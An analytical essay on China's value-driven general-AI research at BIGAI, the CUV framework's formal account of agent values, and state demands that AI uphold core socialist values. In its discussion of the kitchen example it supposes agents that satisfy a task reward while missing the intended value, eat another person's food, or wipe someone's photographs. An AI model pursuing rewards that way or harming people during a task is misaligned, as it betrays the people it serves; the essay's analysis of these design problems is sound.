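# Explicit value systems in Chinese general-intelligence research and the state's demand for socialist values in AI

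## General-intelligence research in China and the official call for socialist values

A few Chinese laboratories are trying to reach general intelligence by giving an artificial agent its own stated set of values, from which it works out what to do. Most AI products today instead run on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. The best known laboratory taking the values-based approach is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the computer scientist Zhu Songchun (Song-Chun Zhu in Western name order) has directed since 2020 with state backing. Over the same period, Chinese regulators have told AI companies to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values for the nation, society and the individual.

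Some analysts worry about the combination of these two facts. If a laboratory in Beijing writes values into machines by hand, the party-state could presumably have it write in the Party's values. Whether that follows depends partly on what Zhu's group means by a value, what exactly the regulators have asked for, and whom they have asked.

### The term 通用人工智能

Chinese planners and laboratories use the term 通用人工智能 (tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng), literally "general artificial intelligence". Translators often turn it into "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which to most English readers means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can.

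In *China's Advanced AI Research*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) argue that the Chinese word order changes the meaning of "artificial general intelligence". In the usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, "general" describes "artificial intelligence", so the term covers AI that can handle a broad range of tasks and does not imply copying the human mind. After reviewing hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that the term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability, match it, or exceed it in some or all domains. The form that mirrors the English "AGI", 人工通用智能, is far less common.

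So officials who write that they support 通用人工智能 may mean human-level machines, or just software that can do more than one job. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, cites a phrase in the State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan about data-driven mathematical models and theory of 通用人工智能. He translates the term as AGI and takes the phrase as evidence that the leadership had made general intelligence a research target by then. On the CSET reading, the phrase could refer to something much more modest. Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term by name, which seems inconsistent with the phrase he quotes.

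His case is stronger for later years. The Beijing city government used the term in the title of its 2023 policy measures. In November 2026 Hong Kong's innovation secretary, Sun Dong, told a conference that the current national five-year plan supports exploring paths to 通用人工智能, as HK01's *世界互聯網大會｜李強：反對築數字鐵幕 孫東分享香港智能體發展* (2026) reported.

Hannas and colleagues made a second claim in 2022 that has held up less well. They complained that Western talk of AGI mixes problem-solving ability with other human traits such as emotion, consciousness and morality, and thought China was less committed to that human-centred picture. Yet CSET's summary of *China's Cognitive AI Research* describes Chinese scientists who seek to replicate human cognition, "along with affect and motivation". By 2025 Hannas, Chang and colleagues, in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, themselves defined general AI as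 the point where computers reach or exceed human skills at most or all tasks. That is close to the everyday sense of AGI, and it fits BIGAI, whose plan includes human-like motivation.

### Zhu Songchun and BIGAI

Zhu was born in 1968 in Ezhou, Hubei province, and spent nearly half his life in the United States, according to *'I have to do it'* (Thao and Ngo, 2025). At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), he became a leading figure in computer vision, the field of getting machines to interpret images.

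Zhu helped to build the approach he now criticises. A profile on the website of BIGAI, which he directs, credits him with pioneering data-driven statistical methods and with creating what it calls the world's first large-scale annotated image dataset, at the Lotus Hill Institute in 2005. He later came to think that big datasets and specialised models would never produce true intelligence. He explains this with Yangmingism, a Chinese school of philosophy which holds that the reality we see depends on how our minds perceive it. He takes from it the idea of top-down processing. A bottom-up system starts from the data and extracts patterns, while in a top-down system, what the perceiver already expects and wants shapes how it interprets the data. Zhu thinks AI needs a top-down framework.

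He moved back to China in 2020. NDTV, retelling The Guardian's *'I have to do it'* (2025), attributes the move both to US–China tension, which had hindered his collaborations and funding, and to China's heavy investment. American lawmakers later demanded to know how funders including UCLA and the Pentagon had overlooked his Chinese ties. In 2023 he joined China's top political advisory body, where, The Guardian reported, he proposed that the country treat AI as urgently as a nuclear weapons programme.

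BIGAI opened in late 2020 with backing from the Beijing municipal government and the ministries of science and of education, and with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. The main outside study of its early years is CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*. According to CSET's summary of that study, BIGAI was the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly made AGI its sole mission. It had room for 1,000 staff and had recruited about 30 top scientists with degrees from leading American and British research universities. Zhu had compared the project to "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. CSET was writing for American policymakers and urged them to watch China's AI work more closely, so it emphasised talent and strategic intent. The summary's only remark about values is that BIGAI hopes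 to give AI a "common sense" in line with how humans understand the physical world and the rules for living in it.

Zhu's slogan for the method is "small data, big task", which he contrasts with the "big data, small task" of language models like ChatGPT. Companies train these models on as much text as they can gather to do one narrow task, predicting what comes next. The models gain a wide range of abilities as a by-product, and further training shapes them into a usable product. Zhu thinks the mark of intelligence is reasoning to a goal from very little input, so he wants an agent that has goals in some environment and needs few examples.

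The BIGAI researchers want their agents to generate their own tasks, whereas a chatbot gets its tasks from users. They look to values to supply the goals these agents need. This is why the laboratory, which first criticized language models over data, went on to develop a theory of values.

CSET reports that Zhu rejected large language models as both methodologically misguided and economically infeasible. Scientists still dispute the first claim, and the second looks weak now that Chinese firms have built and sold such models so widely. By January 2025 he had softened his position, at least in public. At a Peking University forum that month, he argued that China should take its own path instead of following the American focus on data and computing power. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) reports that he recommended several routes at once, including models of human cognition, new algorithms and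 small data. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's top state-funded institutes were also exploring alternatives to large models, while large models continued to receive a significant part of the country's AI investment.

### The twelve values

The Communist Party set out the core socialist values at its Eighteenth Congress in November 2012. They come in three groups of four.

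- For the nation: prosperity (富强), democracy (民主), civility (文明) and harmony (和谐).
- For society: freedom (自由), equality (平等), justice (公正) and the rule of law (法治).
- For the individual: patriotism (爱国), dedication to one's work (敬业), integrity (诚信) and friendliness (友善).

A reader in a liberal democracy might accept most of these twelve values but disagree about what they mean, and in China the Party has the final say. The rule of law is one example. In an analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nancy Yu asked four Chinese chatbots whether China has the rule of law or only rule by law, in which the state uses law as a tool without being bound by it. The government says it practises a socialist rule of law, but many Western scholars deny this because the courts are not independent. So when regulators tell a company to uphold the twelve values, the company will reasonably take this as an instruction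 to respect the official interpretation of them.

The list would also be awkward for an engineer to implement. Integrity and friendliness are traits a single agent could have, but prosperity and the rule of law describe a country, and somebody would have to decide what a household robot should do differently to promote them.

### What officials have asked of AI

The 2017 plan is mainly about capability. Besides general AI, the State Council wanted systems that people can explain and that generalise well to new situations. The passages on law and ethics call for research into AI ethics, an ethical framework for people who work alongside machines, and a code of conduct for those who develop and design AI products. These demands apply to people, and the passages do not specify what values a machine should have.

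China's demand for socialist values in AI came with its rules for chatbots. In April 2023 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules requiring AI-generated content to reflect core socialist values. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI services to uphold core socialist values and bars them from generating content that incites subversion of state power, harms national security or violates a long list of other bans. Yu's summary also includes both the duty and the bans. The draft applied the duty to the content, while the final text applies it to providers and users. Both versions put it in the same sentence as the list of forbidden content, so it seems natural to read the values as a standard for the system's output.

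The next item in Article 4 supports that reading. It requires providers to take steps against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other characteristics when they design algorithms, select training data, and build and optimise models. The regulators could evidently have written a similar design rule for socialist values, but they applied those values to services and output instead. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a company whose chatbot must give acceptable answers will train it to do so, and Yu reports that developers have to fine-tune their models towards core socialist values before they can register them.

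The Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. The 2023 rules therefore do not require a demonstration agent in BIGAI's laboratory to uphold any values.

In 2026 the rule-making turned to systems that act or keep people company, and the official vocabulary is noticeably different.

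The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies have issued new rules on human-like AI, which were in force by August 2026. That month, *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, in the overseas edition of the People's Daily (人民日报海外版), explained that the rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and way of talking, and that offer the public sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and scientific research are exempt if they involve no such interaction. The main worries are emotional dependence, manipulation and confusion about whether one is talking to a machine. The December 2025 draft also had a clause requiring providers to use training datasets that conform to core socialist values. That clause applies at an earlier stage of development than Article 4 does, though it still does not set a system's goals. TongTong, the simulated child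 that is BIGAI's demonstration agent, would probably come under these rules if the institute offered it to the public as a companion.

Three central bodies, again including the Cyberspace Administration, issued a policy document on AI agents in the same year. They define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own. According to *中國三部門聯合發表新規 推動智能體規範應用與創新發展*, from the financial news site 鉅亨網, the document's four principles are that agents should be safe and controllable, and that their development should be orderly, driven by innovation and led by applications. The authorities also want tighter control of how agents behave. Core socialist values are not among the four principles, but the phrase could well appear later in the document, since Chinese officials use it routinely.

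These officials also mean something different by "agent" than Zhu does. Chen Xi, a researcher at a state planning institute, told Xinhua that an agent has a large model as its foundation, and Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, described it as a large model plus memory, tools and planning (Zhou, Wang and Li 2026, *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业*). Neither mentioned a component for values.

Xi Jinping's keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2026 followed the same pattern. Lin and Chen, interviewing the engineer Gong Ke for the *Global Times*, list its four themes as openness and innovation, secure and controllable AI, mutual learning between civilisations, and better global governance. In November the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran an opinion article, which is not binding, whose title means "Shape AI's values with the common values of all humanity" (人民日报, *用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能价值观*,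 2026). Of the 2026 material, this comes closest to treating values as something the AI itself has, but it uses a different list of values. The "common values of all humanity" are Xi's foreign-policy formula of peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. The article opens with his speech to business leaders at that month's Asia-Pacific summit, so the choice may simply reflect an international audience.

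There is some pressure for a rule that would reach further into AI development. *智能之治* (Fu, Chang and Su, 2026), a commentary on a Hunan news site, calls for China's planned general AI law to protect "ideological security" (意识形态安全) throughout, and for oversight to cover design and training as well as deployment. The legislature is not bound to follow this proposal, but the State Council has put comprehensive AI legislation on its 2026 work plan, and the law's scope is still open. Regulators may already be widening their reach without a new law. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a third edition of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, extends oversight to agents and open-source models. Mills writes for a small trade site, so the report deserves caution until a better source confirms it.

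### Values in the weights and values on the page

These demands all concern values, but a machine can have values in two different ways, and most of the disagreement about BIGAI comes from this difference.

A language model's values are implicit, since no one writes them into its code. Engineers train the model on text and then fine-tune it, often with people rating its answers, which adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the answers are closer to what the raters like. The resulting preferences are spread through those parameters, and the only straightforward way to find them is to ask the model questions and look at its answers. When Yu put statements about politics to Chinese chatbots, the version of Alibaba's Qianwen on an international platform defended mocking national leaders as free speech, while the version on a Chinese platform answered that it depended on the country. Qianwen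 and another model, Baichuan, sometimes reversed their answers when she switched language or opened a new chat. Some of this may be due to keyword filters on the Chinese platforms rather than the models themselves, and four chatbots in 2024 are a small sample. Still, it would be hard to tell from those answers what Qianwen's view on mocking leaders was, or whether it had one.

An agent with explicit values keeps them in a separate component. The designers write down what the agent is trying to improve, for instance one measure for health and another for responsibility, and the agent compares possible actions by how well they score. In principle, an outsider could read and change that component without altering the agent's skills. A 2023 post on BIGAI's English-language site describes related work, a framework that lets robots infer a human partner's values in real time so that they can complete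 a complicated task together. "Values" there means what a person cares about while doing a job, which is very different from patriotism, though much of the debate uses the same word for both.

Writing principles down is not enough to make values explicit in this sense. A company can train a language model on a plain-language list of principles that anyone can read, but the model's behavior still depends on parameters that nobody can read in the same way, and the model may not follow the list.

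When Chinese officials call for AI with core socialist values, they could want either of two things. The first is a system that gives acceptable answers, which a company can largely achieve by fine-tuning an ordinary language model and adding filters. The most natural reading of the rules published in 2023 is that they require this kind of system. The second is an agent that has those values as its goals and acts on them without being prompted. If the state wants such an agent, a design like BIGAI's might be very useful to it.

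## How the CUV framework represents values and turns them into action

A designer who wants an agent to work from stated values has to write the values down in some form and give the agent a procedure for getting from a value to an action. Zhu's group published its fullest attempt at both in July 2026, in a six-author paper that lists Zhu last. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes any intelligent agent, whether a person, a monkey or a machine, by three components. C is its cognitive architecture, meaning the parts of its mind and how they connect. U is its set of skills, called potential functions in the paper. V is its set of value functions, which cover urges, preferences, social affections and the good of individuals or groups.

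The CUV framework represents an agent as a point in a space whose coordinates are C, U and V. Two agents with the same skills but different values are at different points, and an agent moves through the space as it learns.

The article is a formal proposal and reports no experiment. It lists the functions an agent would need and specifies each one's inputs and outputs, but mostly leaves open how to compute them. Its proofs concern how C, U and V would change over time if they followed certain equations, and the proofs would hold whatever the values were.

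### The notation for skills, values and architecture

The framework's notation is most complete for skills, which form a set U = {u1, u2, …, uN}. Each u takes in a scene x, which is whatever the agent can observe, such as an image or a sentence, and returns an output suited to its task, such as the names of the objects in view. A skill can be a neural network, in which case θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. N may be enormous, but only the skills that an agent performs above some threshold of accuracy count as its "activated" U space. The definition allows a language model to be one of the skills.

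He and colleagues describe V in much less detail. They picture it as a long vector, or list of numbers, with one entry for each human need, such as health, wealth or peace. A situation in which the agent has eaten well but lost its savings would score high on health and low on wealth. They give no formula for any single value function, saying only that the value outcome is an "unknown underlying function" of the agent's structured description of the scene, and that the agent learns about it by acting and observing the results.

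The framework's values are explicit in a limited sense. A designer would put "health" on the list, but the agent would have to learn what makes a situation healthy. In *The Tong Test*, an earlier paper from the same group about how to test general AI, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) wrote that an agent's value system could be explicit, implicit or a mixture. They suggested that the designer could either define value functions from prior knowledge, for instance by giving human safety a high value, or tune the functions with human feedback while the agent explores. The second method is fairly close to how companies already fine-tune language models.

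C connects U and V. It contains a value selector, a skill selector and a "cognitive core" that interprets the scene and plans. C is also meant to include theory of mind, the ability to model what others believe and want, although none of the defined modules is devoted to it. Peng and colleagues used only U and V, so C is the main addition in the newer account, and it handles most of the steps from value to action.

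### V0, V+ and V++

He and colleagues sort values into three levels.

- V0 covers the individual's own interests. The examples are physiological needs (health, safety and satiety) and personal emotional needs (pleasure, comfort and cleanliness).
- V+ covers relations between individuals. Here the authors list recognition, privacy and belonging, along with values that concern other people, such as reputation, etiquette and responsibility.
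- V++ covers collective and social values. Their examples come from the governance of a society: democracy, civilization and the rule of law.

An agent begins at V0 and moves up when it has "sufficiently" satisfied the lower level, but no numerical threshold is given. This resembles Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people turn to friendship and esteem once they are fed and safe. Peng and colleagues cited Maslow and other psychological theories of values to justify five levels, running from survival to group values. The paper by He and colleagues has three levels and does not explain the change.

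An agent needs more advanced skills as its values develop. At V0 it needs U0 skills such as movement, vision and basic language. Once it cares about its reputation or about being polite, it needs the more advanced U+ skills to guess what other people intend and feel. At U++ it can handle the social communication that families, communities and nations need. In the framework, an agent keeps learning without a person setting it exercises because it wants things that its present skills can't get it.

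The article uses monkeys to illustrate how learning driven by values can stall. The authors suppose that most monkeys value food, survival and reproduction, and stop improving once they have learned enough to secure these. They call this "lying flat", Chinese slang for opting out of the struggle to get ahead. They add that monkeys are physically able to rub sticks together but never pursue fire, because nothing in their V makes fire worth having. If so, the values a designer gives an agent would limit its abilities as well as its conduct, since an agent with few values would have no reason to learn most of what people can do.

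The three V++ examples (democracy, the rule of law and "civilization") all match values on the Party's list of twelve. "Civilization" is another common translation of 文明, or civility. He and colleagues do not mention the Party's list, and democracy and the rule of law could appear on anyone's list of political values. But "civilization" is an odd name for a value in English and a normal one in Chinese official usage, so they probably had the official list somewhere in mind. They do not say how an agent would score a situation for any of the three.

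The order of the levels would be awkward for a regulator. Read strictly, it means an agent would attend to the rule of law only after taking care of its own comfort, and a government that wanted law-abiding machines would presumably want the opposite order. The authors may not intend so strict a reading, since they are describing how people mature. Elsewhere they say that an agent might have to pursue a high-level goal such as sustainability while dealing with more immediate concerns.

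### A hungry agent in a kitchen

He and colleagues explain the cycle from value to action mainly through the example of a hungry agent in a kitchen. The agent has to decide what it currently cares about, pick the skills that might help, and work out what is in front of it. Then it imagines a better situation, acts to bring it about, and learns from the result.

**Choosing a value.** The value selector decides which values count at the moment. The authors write it as

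V_select(V; θ_agent)

where V is the set of values and θ_agent is the agent's profile, a set of parameters that represents its preferences. The output has one element for each value, which indicates whether the value is active. Suppose V held only satiety, comfort, responsibility and reputation. For the hungry agent the selector might return 1, 0, 0, 0. The authors mention a very diligent agent that puts finishing its work ahead of comfort, and for that agent the selector might return 0, 0, 1, 0 in the same kitchen.

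The formula's inputs include neither the scene x nor the agent's hunger, although the example depends on both. According to the text, the selector must take account of the surroundings and of internal states such as energy. Including hunger in θ_agent would make the profile change with every meal, so it would no longer describe a lasting character. The omission of the scene is probably an oversight, since the next function does include it.

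They also leave unclear whether the selector switches values on and off or weighs them. The output described above is a set of switches, but in discussing learning, they write that the selector might increase the weight on a value. The difference matters whenever two values conflict. A quick, unhealthy snack and a slow, nutritious meal both satisfy hunger, so to choose between them the agent needs to know how much it values health compared with time.

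**Choosing skills.** The skill selector takes the skills, the selected values and the scene:

U_select(U, V_select, x; θ_Uselect)

For the hungry agent, the selector might pick vision to find food and judge whether it is fit to eat, language to read a recipe or ask someone a question, and motion to open the refrigerator and cook. The selector's parameters, θ_Uselect, are learnable, so in principle it gets better at matching skills to needs.

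**Describing the scene.** The agent then builds a parse graph, a network of nodes and links. In the kitchen, the nodes stand for things such as the stove, the pot and the ingredients, and the links for relations such as the pot being on the stove or the stove heating the pot. The function is

PG_Gen(x, U_select; θ_PG)

and the authors allow it to be anything, including a neural network. They suggest combining an object detector with a graph neural network, which is a network designed to process linked items. The detector finds the objects and where they are, and the graph neural network works out how they relate. For training, people or other agents would label scenes with their own parse graphs, and the system would adjust θ_PG to reduce the difference between its graphs and theirs.

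According to the paper, both components train on large labelled datasets, which is in some tension with Zhu's slogan of "small data, big task". A defender could reply that the slogan is about taking on new tasks, and that an agent may need a lot of data to learn to see before it can learn a task like cooking from very little.

The parse graph is also less neutral than it sounds, because different people see the same kitchen differently. The framework is meant to represent all these views. The paper calls the system "cognitively complete" if, for every graph a person might form of a scene, some setting of θ_PG would produce it. It then restricts this to "reasonable" cognition and actions. These include washing vegetables, chopping, cooking and cleaning, but the agent need not consider dismantling the whole kitchen, even though a human could do it. The paper does not say who decides what is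 reasonable, which would be much harder to decide in a social scene than in a kitchen.

**Imagining a better scene.** The planner produces a second parse graph, this time of a future that the agent expects to score higher on the selected values:

PG_PlanGen(x, U_select, V_select; θ_PGplan)

The hungry agent might imagine a scene in which it has cooked a meal from scratch, or one in which it has microwaved something, since either would raise its satiety. Its task is then to get from the present graph to the imagined one, so it has set its own task without being asked. Peng and colleagues define a task in much the same way, as a change from one state to another, such as from an empty cup to a full one. Their example is another monkey, whose hunger gives it the goal of eating bananas. It can't jump two metres to reach them, so it climbs the tree. The goal comes from its values, and its knowledge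 of cause and effect limits how it can reach the goal.

Planning is difficult because the value function is unknown. V_select indicates that satiety matters now, but to choose between cooking and using the microwave, the agent has to predict how much each option would satisfy it and how much each would harm anything else it values. He and colleagues expect the agent to learn this from experience. They define "task completeness" as the ability to find every possible target graph that would raise the agent's values, along with a path to each from the present graph. They acknowledge that a real agent will probably find only approximate solutions, as when a novice cook makes a bad dinner.

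**Acting.** The agent now needs a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state. The authors use the standard formulation from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The best policy is the one that maximises

E_π [ Σ_t γ^t r(state_t, action_t) ]

Here r is the reward for taking an action in a state, and E_π is the average outcome under the policy π. The discount factor γ, normally a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the kitchen, chopping vegetables evenly might earn a positive reward and chopping them unevenly a lower one. Boiling water might earn nothing until the agent uses the water, so the agent must learn to credit rewards to much earlier steps. According to the paper, any learning algorithm can be used once the task and its rewards are defined.

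The reward r and the values in V are different quantities, and no formula in the article turns one into the other. According to the article, the policy maximises the task reward and "thereby" increases the selected values, which is a large assumption. An agent rewarded for even slices could cut them perfectly and still make a poor dinner, and an agent rewarded for eating could eat someone else's food. Whoever specifies r has to make sure that it tracks the value, a problem that designers of ordinary reinforcement-learning systems already face. The article doesn't give a general solution, which would be the most useful thing the framework could offer.

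After the meal, the agent gets two kinds of feedback. The task reward tells it how well it cooked. Value feedback covers several values at once. For example, the agent might be full but have wasted food and taken far too long. The paper acknowledges that value feedback can be subjective, and that the same action might count as good or bad depending on the agent's current priorities or other people's views. An agent that keeps getting negative feedback for waste might become more efficient or give sustainability a higher priority.

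The agent then updates both selectors. If prioritising health consistently earns higher rewards, the value selector might give health more weight, and if a skill keeps proving effective, the skill selector might choose it more often. The authors want the updates to be stable enough to prevent erratic behaviour and flexible enough for the agent to adapt, and they leave the algorithm for this to future work.

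If success in this loop strengthens the value that the agent was pursuing, the agent may come to care most about whatever it is good at, a possibility the paper does not discuss. For example, an agent that cooks badly but cleans well could come to value cleanliness most. The value selector's parameters are θ_agent, so the update would also change the agent's profile unless a designer froze some of them.

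### Where cultural norms enter

Culture enters mainly through that profile, θ_agent. He and colleagues say that it can encode innate preferences as well as "learned cultural or societal norms", and that it determines how an agent makes trade-offs, such as health against wealth. Their example is individualism and collectivism. An individualist and a collectivist agent would have the same list of values but rank them differently. If two hungry agents each found the last portion of food in a shared kitchen, the individualist might eat it and the collectivist might leave it for somebody else, even though both had satiety and responsibility in V.

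In theory, a designer who wanted an agent to follow one society's norms could just set its profile, without inventing new values. But He and colleagues describe the profile as a "latent embedding", which in machine learning normally means a set of learned numbers without individual labels. A person inspecting the agent could read "responsibility" in its list of values, but could not look up how much responsibility counts against comfort. In this respect the profile is like the parameters of a language model.

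The agent would still be easier to inspect than a language model in one way, because the selector's output has labels. An engineer could record which values the selector activated in thousands of situations and check whether the pattern matched what the designers intended.

Norms could also enter at other points. Someone chooses which values V starts with. The agent can acquire new ones from the demonstrations of more experienced agents, which the paper compares to children imitating their parents, so the choice of teachers matters. The people who label the training scenes bring their own ideas of what is happening in a room. Someone also has to decide which actions are reasonable. A laboratory, or a government instructing one, might have influence at any of these points, and changing the profile alone would not affect them.

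Zhu has described the origin of norms differently. In the abstract for his 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, he promised to discuss how morality and social norms emerge from the CUV framework, as a solution to the safety of general AI. The 2026 article has something like this in the rise from V0 to V++, where an agent starts to care about others once it has looked after itself. But the article assumes this rise, based on how people develop, and does not derive it from the equations, so the norms in θ_agent have to come from the agent's upbringing or its designers.

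Peng and colleagues called for independent systems to regulate the tasks that a value-driven agent sets itself and how it carries them out, rather than relying on its values alone. The cognitive architecture in the 2026 article has no such component. A designer could add one, but would then have to decide what it should forbid, which raises the question of norms again.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

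He and colleagues present reinforcement learning as a simple case of their framework. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward for one task and the agent learns to maximise it. In their terms, that single reward is the agent's V and never changes, so the agent disregards everything outside the task. An agent rewarded for cooking has no reason to wipe up a spill unless it gets in the way of the cooking. A CUV agent could notice the spill, find that cleanliness now mattered more than dinner, and set itself the task of cleaning.

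Reinforcement learning already uses "value" as a technical term for the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards if it follows a given policy. That value depends on the task, whereas Peng and colleagues want values that do not. An agent might prefer tidiness to mess, cooperation to competition or blue to red, whatever task it was doing.

The difference is real but may be smaller than the article suggests. Researchers have long trained reinforcement-learning agents on several rewards at once, using weights to balance them. A selector that raises and lowers the priority of fixed values is much like a reward function whose weights vary with the situation. The claim that V itself grows clearly goes beyond this, since an agent that once cared only about food would come to care about its reputation. The article describes this growth at length but gives no procedure for adding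 a new value to an agent.

The authors also claim that their framework contains the other main learning methods as special cases. They place supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, in U, and reinforcement learning in C. They place active learning, in which the system looks for informative examples itself, in U in their introduction but in both U and V later. This works for sorting existing methods, but it doesn't show that a system built on the framework would outperform any of them.

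### Comparison with Soar and ACT-R

Researchers have been building cognitive architectures for about four decades. The best known are Soar, designed for general AI agents, and ACT-R, which psychologists mainly use to model how people think. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes how both represent goals and choose actions. Each has a working memory that holds the current situation and goals, and a store of rules for what to do when working memory contains certain things. When several rules or actions fit, the architecture chooses partly by utility, a number that rises or falls with the rewards that followed earlier choices.

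A hungry Soar agent would have the goal of eating in working memory. Some rules might propose opening the refrigerator and others using the microwave, and the option with the better record would tend to win. If the agent couldn't decide, Soar would create a subproblem to reason about the choice. It can also store the solution as a new rule, and so acquire skills. But neither architecture has a standing list of values that would produce the goal of eating, so a programmer or an earlier rule has to supply it.

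Laird pointed to a version of the gap that BIGAI is trying to fill. In both architectures, either rules or built-in computations produce the reward. Laird wrote that rules are convenient and flexible but become a problem when a new task needs new reward rules. Some researchers have tried to give Soar motives of its own. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), an experimental version drew reward from the agent's own appraisal of its situation, but this is not part of the standard architecture. Laird counted intrinsic reward among the built-in computations that both architectures can use, so the sources differ somewhat on how experimental it is.

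The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is less famous but comes closer to V. In this model, an agent's beliefs about the world and its explicit desires together generate options. According to Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, the agent then filters the options into intentions and sticks with an intention until some condition makes it reconsider. In effect, the agent acts on a written list of what it wants. He and colleagues do not discuss BDI, but their framework would add the levels to it, as well as learning, since Fan and Lan list no learning mechanism for BDI.

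He and colleagues say that Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, CLARION, rest on different assumptions and so are hard to compare, handle only specific simple tasks, generalise poorly, and lack inspiration from biology. The first criticism is hard to reconcile with Laird's paper, which compares two of them in detail and finds that they share most of their structure. The last is an odd criticism of ACT-R, which stands out among such architectures for its specific commitments to biology, as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* notes. The criticisms about simple tasks and generalisation are fairer, but the CUV article has no test results showing that its own design does better.

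Laird's paper also helps show how well a CUV agent would know its own values. In Soar and ACT-R, an agent can read its goals, which are in working memory, but not the utilities that steer its choices. Laird describes a "wall" between the two. He and his colleagues want agents that understand their own values, because they think people will need this to trust the agents. The CUV formulas pass the selected values to the planner and the skill selector, so the rest of the agent would have access to them. A CUV agent could therefore report that it was putting responsibility ahead of comfort. But θ_agent appears only in the value selector, so the agent would have no direct access to the numbers that made it do so.

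## The researchers' case for building values in

Zhu usually uses the word "heart" when he argues for value-driven machines. In August 2023 he told CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, that the future of AI rests on building a heart for the machine (*Chinese philosophy aligns well with development of AI*, 2023). He believes a machine without needs does not know what to do. He and his colleagues have since added arguments about trust, the values that language models pick up from their data, and how people could inspect an agent's motives.

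### What "heart" means

The Chinese word 心 (xīn) covers both heart and mind, so "giving machines a heart" (为机器立心) is less sentimental than it sounds in English. Zhu used the phrase as the title of a 2025 book. It echoes a famous line by the eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai, who wanted scholars to "establish a heart for heaven and earth". In Tencent Technology's *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (2026), an interview from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zhu explained that giving machines a heart means giving an agent inner goals, value judgement and a structure for understanding other people.

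In the 2023 interview, Zhu Songchun gave "heart" two meanings, the value system and the process of learning. He credited the first to Wang Yangming (1472–1529). For the second he cited the neo-Confucian Zhu Xi (1130–1200) and a concept that CGTN translates as "texture". This is probably 理 (lǐ), more often translated as "principle" or "pattern", the order that runs through all things. Zhu Xi taught that people discover this order by studying one thing after another, while Wang held that it is already in the heart. Zhu Songchun wants his machines to start with values and also have a way of learning from the world. Combining the two ideas seems sensible for an engineer, although the two schools argued over this point for centuries.

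An engineer can't use Wang's philosophy to choose a machine's values, however. Wang thought that everybody is born knowing right from wrong and needs only to clear away selfish desires. A machine has no innate moral knowledge, so somebody has to decide which values to put in its heart.

He and colleagues also quote Confucius, who said that the superior man is aware of righteousness and the inferior man of advantage. They use the saying to illustrate that individuals have different value spaces, but Confucius was ranking people. His superior man puts what is right ahead of his own advantage, whereas a CUV agent starts with its own interests.

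The golden rule comes closer to an instruction that a machine could follow. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reprints a March 2025 feature on Zhu's work from the journal *Science*. According to the feature, which BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported, an agent with theory of mind might be able to follow the rule because it could put itself in another's place. The English text gives the positive version, "do unto others as you would have them do unto you". The Chinese text gives Confucius's negative version, not to impose on others what you would not want yourself. A household robot following the positive version would interfere a good deal more, because the negative version mostly tells an agent to hold back. Both versions also assume that the agent wants roughly what people want. An agent that didn't mind losing its memory could follow either one and still see nothing wrong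 with wiping somebody's photographs.

### Motives and open-ended tasks

Zhu's most developed argument concerns what an agent does when nobody has given it a task. The *Science* feature gives the example of a baby sitting on the floor and crying, and suggests that an agent's response can show a lot about its common sense and grasp of social situations. A housekeeping robot working through a list of chores would keep vacuuming. Its designers could add crying babies to the list, but they could never foresee everything that might happen in a house. An agent that cared about the child would work out for itself that helping was more important than the chores.

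Zhu therefore puts motives into his definition of general intelligence. He told Tencent Technology that a general system must handle an unlimited range of tasks, generate tasks for itself and act on values, meaning that it knows why it is doing something and what it should and should not do. In *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), the published text of his speech at the same conference, he calls intelligence subjective and internally generated, and contrasts it with the passive fitting of outside data. His favourite comparison is between a parrot, which can imitate many words, and a crow, which gets what it wants in the real world. According to the *Science* feature, he was already comparing statistical models to parrots in 2017.

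He and colleagues also compare intelligent agents to entrepreneurs, who succeed by noticing unmet needs. They think an agent must likewise understand human needs before it can find the right tasks, and conclude that AI should learn to emulate people before it tries to do things that people cannot.

All this makes a good case that an agent in an open-ended setting needs something that functions as values. It is much less clear that the values must be in a separate component. A language model trained on a great deal of writing about crying babies, and given a standing instruction to look after the household, might well stop vacuuming too. Its priorities would come partly from the instruction and partly from its trained parameters.

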